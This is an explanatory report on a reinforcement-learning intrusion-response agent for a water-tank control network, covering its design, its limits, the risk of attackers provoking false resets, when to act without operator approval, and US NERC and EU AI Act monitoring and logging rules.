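Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, trained a reinforcement-learning agent, not a language model, that responds to intrusions without waiting for a person. They built a software replica of a small industrial network with two operator displays, an engineering workstation, two PLCs and two water tanks.

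Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six packet counts. One covers traffic between the network's segments, three cover traffic between the office network and each supervisory machine, and two cover traffic between the supervisory machines and each PLC. The agent sees neither message contents nor water levels. It can do nothing, reset one supervisory machine, reset one tank process, or reset everything. A reset reboots the target, renews its credentials and changes its network address, which can briefly interrupt the process.

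The researchers attacked the replica over 14 days and recorded 40,000 of these 30-second periods. Learning how the counts vary with every possible state of the network would have taken about 100 million, so they modelled only how the counts vary with the attacker's current action. They then trained the agent in a faster simulation, which took about an hour on a laptop processor. The agent learned to keep its total penalty low:

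| Situation or action | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Attacker has scanned a supervisory machine | 0.2 per period |
| Attacker has broken into it | 1.5 per period |
| Attacker has learned how it controls the PLCs | 3.5 per period |
| Attacker has corrupted a tank process | 10 per period |
| Agent resets a supervisory machine | 2 |
| Agent resets a tank process | 3 |

These penalties determine how readily the agent interrupts a tank. Over a single period, the penalty is 3 for a reset and 10 for corruption, so a reset is worthwhile once the chance of corruption exceeds 30%. If the agent always reset at exactly 30%, seven in ten of its resets would interrupt a healthy tank. Raising the reset penalty to 9 would raise the threshold to 90%. The actual threshold may be lower, because the agent plans over 100 periods and corruption continues until a reset ends it. Plant engineers would have to set these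 values, because the right penalty for interrupting a town's water supply differs from that for a test tank.

The best version of the agent keeps 500 guesses about how far the intruder has got and updates them every period. Le and Stadler tested it on the replica in 20 episodes against each of three attackers. One went straight for the tanks, another explored the network first, and the third avoided machines that the agent had recently reset. Against all three, the agent's total penalty was close to that of an agent that could see the true state of the network. In simulation, Le and Stadler's agent beat a simpler rule based on the expected cost of leaving each component alone.

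The agent did worse on the replica than in simulation, as the researchers expected, and a real plant would differ further. The total penalty combines damage with resets, so it does not show how often the agent reset a healthy tank. Every 50-minute episode also included an attacker, whereas a real plant might go months without one. The agent makes a decision every 30 seconds, so mistaken resets in even 0.1% of decisions would cause about three interruptions a day.

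Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, also points out that the agent updates its guesses with a model of how the attacker behaves, so an unfamiliar attacker could make them wrong. Le and Stadler did not test other networks or types of attack, and they leave operational safety to future work. Pogorelec suggests a simpler use of the method, showing staff the estimated probability that an intruder has broken into each machine so that they can decide whether to reset it.

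### How an attacker might provoke a harmful response

The three test attackers wanted to tamper with the tanks, and none tried to make the agent reset them. A packet count doesn't show who sent the traffic or why, so an attacker might be able to trigger a reset with harmless traffic that resembles an attack, in which case the defence itself would cause the outage.

Resets in quick succession could make this worse. In the example of the three-minute restart, one reset lowers the tank level from 600 to 330 mm, and a second straight afterwards would leave 60 mm. A provoked reset could also destroy evidence in the machine's memory of the real intrusion. The opposite failure, a missed attack, is also possible because an attacker who sends a few ordinary-looking commands may hardly change the counts.

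Engineers could reduce the risk by requiring a second signal, such as a large residual in the tank's balance equation, before any reset. They could also block automatic resets when the water is low and limit them to one a day. An attacker might use up that reset, so later alarms should go to the operator instead of being ignored.

### When to act without an operator's approval

A simple comparison shows when automatic action makes sense. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, H the harm that acting before approval would prevent, and C the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting at once is better on average if:

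p × H > (1 − p) × C

The detector discussed earlier raises about 100 false alarms for every real one, so H would have to be at least 100 times C. If two independent signals agree, about 47% of alarms are real, so H only has to be slightly larger than C. Automatic response therefore depends at least as much on the quality of the alarm as on its speed.

How quickly defenders can act also depends on the action. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of a technician's time if software blocks a setpoint write from an unknown laptop, but it could leave customers without water if the software reboots the PLC. Medairy and Turner propose tiers based on this risk. Software would quarantine suspicious files by itself and revoke credentials after one person confirms. People would still make high-risk decisions, using responses planned in advance for defined conditions.

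Those tiers need adjusting for a plant. Revoking the tank agent's credentials is low-risk if the PLC then holds a fixed setpoint, so software could do it immediately. Revoking the operator display's credentials could leave nobody able to control the tank remotely, so it is high-risk.

The main argument for approval is that operators have information the software lacks. For example, they may know that a colleague repairing a pump has connected a spare laptop. A one-minute phone call can confirm this when packet counts can't. But approval protects the process only if someone is available and actually considers the request.

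Automatic isolation also depends on the plant being able to run without its central controls. Zorz reports that every security chief who answered the question in the SANS survey expected their plant to keep running if attackers compromised the whole office network. Among practitioners, only 15% said they could run critical processes safely by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40% did not know. The sample of leaders was small, but the gap between the two groups is a good reason to rehearse manual operation before letting software disconnect anything. Operators and plant managers should take part, yet only 58% of leaders said their exercises require them.

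Overall, the evidence supports letting software take narrow, reversible steps automatically when they leave the process running. It does not yet support letting software reboot a live process without approval, because nobody has shown how often it would be wrong during normal operation.

### US rules on monitoring inside grid networks

Monitoring will become a legal duty for parts of the North American power grid. *CIP-015-1*, a standard from NERC, which sets the grid's reliability rules, covers traffic inside the protected networks of important grid systems. Grid companies must collect network data, detect unusual activity and evaluate it to decide what to do. They must also protect the data from unauthorised deletion or change.

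The standard requires companies to keep data about activity they have judged anomalous until they finish acting on it, but it does not require them to keep the rest. If a disguised command raises no alarm, the company may have deleted the record investigators need by the time anyone suspects an attack. The standard also sets no time limit for evaluating an alarm.

The US energy regulator, FERC, approved this version in 2025 and its successor, CIP-015-2, on 10 August 2026. The new version extends monitoring to systems that control electronic and physical access to the protected networks. The approval has not yet forced anyone to comply. Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline* sets out the dates:

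| Date | What grid companies must monitor |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2028 | Protected networks of high-impact systems, and of externally connected medium-impact systems at control centres |
| 1 October 2029 | Access-control systems and supporting shared infrastructure at control centres |
| 1 October 2030 | Protected networks of the remaining externally connected medium-impact systems |
| 1 October 2031 | Access-control systems and supporting shared infrastructure at those remaining sites |

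In December 2026, the first deadline is almost two years away and the last is nearly five. The standard does not apply to waterworks, so it would never require anyone to monitor the tank.

### EU rules on AI logs and serious incidents

The EU AI Act applies to AI in water, gas, heating and electricity supply only where the AI serves as a safety component. Software used solely for cybersecurity does not count as one. The tank's agent might count as one if its failure could endanger people or property, though the float switch and the PLC's limits make that harder to argue.

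If the agent counts as high-risk, the plant must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. OpenClaw deletes some logs after 24 hours, which would be a poor fit for this requirement. The AI system's provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, though the first report can be incomplete. The provider must also tell the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. A plant that discovers a serious incident must inform the provider immediately.

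Dehghantanha and Homayoun assign this reporting to investigators with grey-box access, which in the tank example means the plant. The provider would need the plant's records to write an accurate report, so the two should agree in advance on how to share them.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as this one. Plant operators should confirm which date now applies to their system. They have reason to keep the logs in either case, because investigators may need them long before a regulator requests them.
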